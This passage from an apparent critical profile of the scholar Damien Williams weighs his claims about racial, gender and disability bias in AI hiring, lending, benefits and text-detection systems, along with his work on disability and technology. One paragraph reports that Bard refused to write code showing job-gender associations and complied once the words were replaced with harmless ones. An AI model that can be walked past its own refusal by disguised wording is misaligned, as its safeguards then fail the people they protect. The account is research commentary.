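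Capture is also far from complete. Williams himself reports that US regulators ruled against AI-generated voices in February 2024, weeks after a robocall imitated Joe Biden, and that Zoom changed its plans for users' data after a public outcry.

This argument leads Williams to his best-known claim about alignment, which is that AI already follows values that are "very, very human", mostly unexamined, and often "terrible", such as racism, ableism, speed and control. He made the same point in slides for an earlier talk, *On Truth, Values, Knowledge, and Democracy in the Age of Generative “AI”*, where he said that the central question was whose values people want in these technologies.

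Alignment researchers do face that question, and better engineering cannot answer it. An insurer's software might do exactly what the insurer wants and still deny sick people care. Williams is right that an aligned system can do a great deal of harm if "aligned" means only that it obeys its owner.

But alignment researchers also ask how to make a system reliably follow any values at all, including good ones. Williams's claim does not help with that, as his own mushroom example shows. Nobody at Google wanted Bard to recommend poisonous mushrooms. Williams could argue that Google valued speed over safety, but while that might explain why it released Bard before it was ready, it would not explain why Bard gave that answer. The explanation lies in the gap between what the developers wanted and what they trained the system to do, which is the problem alignment researchers study. Putting marginalized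 people in charge of design would change what the designers want, but they would still need a way to get the machine to do it. Williams's claim also does not address the fear that more capable systems will develop goals nobody chose.

### The hiring experiments

Williams relies partly on experiments about jobs and loans to show that the values inside AI are bad. He writes that systems connected with generative AI recommend white male job candidates "almost 100% of the time". He cites Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) and a GeekWire story about it, *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*, but neither source supports that figure.

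Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that turn documents into vectors. They put 120 first names associated with Black or white men or women on 554 real résumés. They measured how close each résumé's vector was to those of 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job. For each comparison between groups, they ran 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations, to see whether one group got significantly more than its share of the selections.

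| Comparison | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

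White men came out ahead of Black men in every test, but ahead of white women in fewer than one test in five. GeekWire wrote that the models preferred other candidates to Black men nearly 100% of the time, and Williams seems to have turned this finding about the least preferred group into one about the most preferred. The percentages are also shares of tests, not of job recommendations, so even 100% would not mean that a white man got every place. The accurate result would have supported his argument better, because Black men did worst even though male names did better overall, which is the kind of joint effect intersectionality would lead one to expect.

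The cause is less certain, because the models may have been reacting partly to how rare a name was. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Real applicants' names also differ in how common they are, so the harm could still be real. Two of the companies behind the models told GeekWire that they had not intended their models for hiring.

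Williams overstates a study of disability in the same way. He says that résumé sorters have been "rejecting any résumé that mentions disability in any way". As Wilson and Caliskan describe that study, ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award highest in only 25% of cases. That is a serious disadvantage, but it is far from automatic rejection.

More recent results are mixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. No later model significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini,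 from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stages of training may explain the shift, but they did not test this. The study also includes only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about that year's models in general.

Other researchers found that results depend on the model and the task. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one version of Gemini scored a weak résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), researchers had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements on a scale of 1 to 10. When the advertisements used coded exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest scores when playing Black job seekers, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. These low scores are harder to call prejudice, because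 a real Black job seeker might also lose interest in such an advertisement.

### The mortgage experiment

Williams reports the mortgage study more accurately. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real loan applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Williams gives this group's approval rates as 95% for white people and under 80% for Black people, a slightly wider gap of more than 15 points.

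He also says that these outcomes can be traced to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot show it, because Bowen and colleagues changed the race on the form and did not examine where the model had learned to respond to race.

Lenders may not use race in these decisions, so labeling applicants by race makes the test artificial. In a 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with names that most people perceive as Black or white. The approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. Both were still statistically significant, so leaving race off the application does not fully solve the problem. All eight models tested recommended higher interest rates for applicants labeled Black, but not all approved fewer of their loans.

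They also told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 percentage points to 0.14. The instruction crudely resembles Williams's bias bracketing, and it worked better than his warnings about the difficulty would suggest. But a bank that added the instruction and checked only its approvals would have missed the remaining gap in interest rates.

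In 2023 Williams predicted that prejudice in systems like ChatGPT would "only increase" as they became more powerful. The hiring results since then do not support this. They fit better with his view that a system's values depend on what its makers choose, since models from different companies and years treated the same kinds of names differently. He also says that an unbiased AI is impossible. The GPT-5.4-mini results do not refute this, because he counts any built-in value as a bias and equal treatment is itself a value. But they do show that a prejudice researchers can measure in one model may be too small to detect in a later one.

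## Disability, religion and public work

Williams gives disability at least as much attention as race and gender, which studies of hiring and lending software usually test for. He was lecturing on disability before he wrote about language models. In *Technology, Disability, and Human Augmentation*, Williams (2017) spoke to a seminar about "means-well" innovation and "inspiration porn", stories that use disabled people to make everyone else feel uplifted.

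### Cyborgs, space and survival

Two years later, in *Heavenly Bodies*, Williams (2019) told the history of the cyborg. He later reused this history in his dissertation, but here he focused more on what Clynes and Kline were trying to do. Kline had helped develop antidepressants, which he hoped would supply brain chemicals that some patients lacked. In 1960 he and Clynes proposed something similar for astronauts, an automatic feedback loop that would help the body cope with radiation and long periods of darkness.

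Williams takes from Shew the idea that everyone would be disabled in space, since no human body can manage there without help. He adds that disabled people would have useful experience, since some already get around by pushing off surfaces with their arms, and people with diabetes watch for small changes in their bodies to stay alive. Several people had made a similar suggestion at "Decolonizing Mars", a 2018 event at the Library of Congress. Williams's claim is a reasonable guess, but he supports it only with testimony and analogy. Researchers could test it by timing how quickly wheelchair users and other people learn to move in simulated weightlessness.

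Williams overstates the history when he concludes that the cyborg was invented "specifically to address the lived experiences of marginalized and oppressed people", since in his own account the inventors wanted to keep astronauts alive. He also writes that "most if not all disabled people are cyborgs". A person with an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose fits the 1960 definition well, but a deaf person who signs and has no implant does not.

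The paper is more convincing about daily life. Williams borrows the word "tryborg" from the writer Jillian Weise, who uses it for people who want the glamour of merging with machines without the upkeep. A prosthesis needs adjusting and an implant can become infected, which people forget when they say that anyone with a smartphone is a cyborg. He also quotes Shew on a friend who had been an amputee for 18 years. The friend chose between crutches and a wheelchair depending on her plans for the day, but when she switched to crutches, people assumed she was recovering.

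In January 2022 Williams applied the same thinking to emergencies on Earth in an article for Slate, which Williams lists as "How Heeding Disabled People Can Help Everyone Survive Crises". *Heavenly Bodies* had already described disabled people, among others, as used to adapting to "suddenly hostile environments". Disabled people make up about 16% of the world's population and are more likely than others to die or fall ill in extreme weather. That is a strong reason to involve them in emergency planning, but it also shows that experience can't replace resources such as electricity for a ventilator whose battery has run out.

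### Benefits and the classroom

In a talk he gave as a doctoral student, *Why AI Research Needs Disabled and Marginalized Perspectives*, Williams said he was concerned with algorithmic systems in use, not with "strong AI". He makes the case at length in *Disabling AI* (Williams, 2024), a handbook chapter adapted from his dissertation. His main new subject there is the software that helps decide how much support disabled people receive.

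Williams writes that some of this software uses past spending on a person's health care to measure need, so people who could never get care appear to need less of it. Other systems assume that one kind of home is best for all disabled people. He relies on the report that followed a January 2020 symposium on these systems at Georgetown Law. He adds that some recipients risk their benefits if they marry or live with a partner. This problem comes from the eligibility rules, which even unbiased software would enforce.

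Williams also asked Google's Bard for help with benefits decisions. It consistently suggested more money for care in a facility than for care at home. He thinks this repeats old decisions that favored institutions. He may be right, but facility care can also cost more to provide. A better test would measure whether each sum covered the person's needs and whether the advice would push people out of their homes. Bard was also not the system used to make real benefits decisions.

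In another experiment, Bard refused to write code displaying its associations between jobs and gender, on the grounds that the result would be discriminatory. It complied when Williams replaced the words with harmless ones such as "canid" and "housepet". Williams treats the refusal as Bard hiding its own weights, the numbers that training produces. But a chatbot writes such code the same way it writes any other text, so by Williams's own "bullshit engine" argument nobody should assume that the code is accurate. He concedes that none of his tests is conclusive, because outsiders cannot see the training data or the weights.

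In the chapter, Williams repeats his call to put marginalized people in authority, but he says nobody should expect the people a system has harmed to work out how to repair it, because that expectation is itself oppressive. The two demands are compatible if companies pay for the repairs and disabled people can choose whether to take part, but not if a company hands its problems to a few disabled employees and calls that leadership.

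Teaching has given Williams his most direct chance to put these ideas into practice. In spring 2023 he taught *DSBA 6010 Disability, Technology, & Artificial Intelligence* in the data science program. In *Technology and Disability*, Shew, Williams and Earle (2025) describe how each of them teaches the subject. Students read mainly disabled authors and treat them as experts on their own lives. They also learn to recognize technoableism, Shew's term for ableism in how people talk about and design technology. Williams had taught the course for three spring semesters to philosophy, data science and public health students. Some arrive critical of technology in general but assume it is always good for disabled people.

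The three describe their experience but do not measure what students learned. Earle, who teaches mostly engineers, says he has had "mixed results" persuading them that disability is not a problem that needs a technical solution. His candor is useful because Williams's plan to change the industry depends partly on training its future staff differently.

### AI-text detectors

Universities also use AI on their students. After ChatGPT appeared, companies began selling detectors that they claim can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Williams objects that detectors may mistake the writing of neurodivergent people, non-native English speakers, women and racial minorities for a machine's. People in these groups often "mask", or adjust how they write to meet other people's expectations, which can make their writing look stiff or overly formal. He thinks teachers start to make the same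 mistake and become sure that they can always recognize machine writing.

The main experiment he cites comes from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 essays, 97.8% were flagged by at least one detector and 19.8% by all seven. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

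These detectors relied largely on how predictable the wording was. Language models tend to choose likely words, and so do people with a small English vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to 11.6%. Williams says that detectors flag masked writing as "anomalous", but these detectors flagged the essays because their wording was too ordinary. The finding does, however, fit a story he repeats from Rua Williams, a scholar at Purdue University, about a student who used ChatGPT to "sound more white".

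Newer detectors can be much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many genres and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, so the 2023 figures no longer describe the best detectors.

A detector with a low average error rate can still be unfair in the way that concerns Williams. Suppose a university checks 1,000 honest essays, 200 of them by non-native speakers, and its detector wrongly flags 4% of those 200 and 0.25% of the rest. The university accuses ten students, an error rate of 1%, but eight of them are non-native speakers. It therefore needs to know the error rate for each group before it punishes anyone.

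Williams's evidence that AI detectors misidentify neurodivergent writers consists mostly of individual cases. He cites Rua Williams and the writer Janelle Shane, who each reported that a detector had classified them as a robot, and says that someone also falsely accused Rua Williams of using AI. These cases show that the error happens but not how often. The watermarks he favors would avoid the problem because they do not depend on a person's style, but they work only on text from companies that use them.

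### What AI does to learning

In April 2025, OpenAI offered American and Canadian students two free months of ChatGPT Plus before their final exams. In a blog post, *ChatGPT is Actively Marketing to Students During University Finals Season*, Williams said that overuse of AI weakens critical thinking and stops students from building basic skills. He argued that people who lack those skills are easier to deceive, which helps authoritarians.

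One study he cites, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, supports the first part only under certain conditions. High school students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later test, taken without it, than students who had practiced without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This fits Williams's view that design choices matter, but not a general claim that AI makes students worse at thinking. The claim that weaker skills lead to authoritarian rule is a much larger inference, which a classroom experiment cannot support.

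In *Failures of “AI” Promise*, on A Future Worth Thinking About, he says that anyone who wants AI in schools and workplaces should have to deal with its known harms first. He would also redefine "AI literacy" as knowing how the systems work and what they cannot do, rather than how to use them. Students probably need both, since it is hard to recognize a chatbot's mistakes without ever having used one.

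Williams has criticized academics as well as companies. His five-page article "Scholars are Failing the GPT Review Process" appeared in Historical Studies in the Natural Sciences in 2024. He later cited it alongside a news report about journals that had published papers containing AI-generated text.

### Religious names and trust

Williams returned to religion in "Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…", which appeared in a 2023 roundtable on religion and algorithms in the journal American Religion. In his 2026 chapter, he refers readers to that piece for a fuller treatment when he discusses the Gospel, a system the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza and Lebanon. He argues that the name makes the machine's output seem certain, even to atheists. He compares this effect to the way people treat mathematics and code as objective, which lets them avoid responsibility for what a program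 does.

In his dissertation, Williams used magic and religion mainly to explain why people build AI. Here he argues that religious language leads people to trust it, which is easier to test. Researchers could give two groups of analysts identical recommendations, attributed to "the Gospel" for one group and to a system with a serial number for the other, and see which group asked more questions. Williams cites no such experiment. He also wrote in 2024 that governments choose these names to give their systems "divine infallibility", a claim about motive that would need evidence from the people who chose the names.

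### Zoom, government and the environment

On August 10, 2023, WIRED published Williams's article "Zoom Became a Part of Daily Life. It Needs to Tell Users Exactly How It's Using Their Data". Zoom's terms of service allowed it to use "Customer Content" for machine learning and AI. After people protested, the company added a promise not to train its models on audio, video or chat without consent. On A Future Worth Thinking About, Williams pointed out that the "customer" might be an employer rather than the person on the call, and that "consent" might only mean clicking yes to use Zoom.

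Zoom then made a second concession. Williams was not satisfied, because he had wanted the company to give users meaningful control and thought it had only dropped the plan. He deserves credit for identifying who would be giving consent, but the outcry and Zoom's first concession both came before his article, and there is no evidence that the article caused the second.

He has also tried to influence government. After the White House released its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, he reported on A Future Worth Thinking About that 14 of the document's 16 uses of "law enforcement" and 10 of its 11 uses of "national security" concerned reasons to set its principles aside. The count supports his complaint that the document was weakest where the state has the most power over people, though it doesn't show how often agencies would use the exceptions.

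In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for advice on AI accountability policies that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe (NTIA 2023). Williams's 2026 chapter cites a reply from "Hague, Douglas C., et al." in its discussion of watermarks. The citation names no other signatories, so it does not show whether Williams was one. NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, and it would be difficult to connect any one of them with later policy.

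His environmental work goes back at least to a 2017 paper on the ecological impact of solar power. In 2025 he contributed "Reimagining 'AI's' Environmental and Sociotechnical Materialities" to an open-access book that grew out of panels at the University of Virginia. On A Future Worth Thinking About, he cites research concluding that AI's growing use of energy and water will keep companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta from meeting their climate goals. He notes that the research leaves out the construction of data centers, and he supports calls to run new ones on renewable power. Renewable power would cut emissions but would not necessarily save water, and it would leave open which uses of AI justify their environmental impact.

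### Reach and influence

Humanity in Deep Space's *Damien Patrick Williams*, a profile for a November 2022 panel, lists Williams on the board of the JustSpace Alliance and on advisory committees for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Disability Inclusion Fund. The Center also published the report on benefits software that he relies on in *Disabling AI*. These posts don't show what the organizations did with his advice.

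He also speaks often to general audiences. He gave the keynote at the Society for Ethics Across the Curriculum's conference in October 2024, and the North Carolina station WRAL profiled him that year. He has discussed his work on Billing's podcast about care, and he talked about bias in technologies from pulse oximeters to language models on the Re-Patterning Podcast.

In December 2025 Williams described his working conditions to Tech Policy Press for *Ask The Experts*, in which Aboulafia (2025) interviewed four professors who teach about disability and technology under the second Trump administration. Williams said that funding lines his groups had applied for disappeared before they heard whether they had won. He also said more students were bringing their concerns into class, whereas Shew had seen two men walk out while she read aloud from disabled authors.

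The clearest evidence of Damien Williams's influence is in scholarship. Later work in disability studies cites *Heavenly Bodies* for the claim that cyborgs have always been about disability, and the paper has 954 recorded downloads on SSRN, a research-sharing site. Others are making related arguments independently. Rua Williams's book *Disabling Intelligences*, which Quinn (2026) discusses in a piece of the same name, describes AI systems as engines of discrimination. No law or company policy is known to have resulted from Damien Williams's advice, and no extended published reply to his work has been found. The most directly relevant objections come from writers who were responding to other people.
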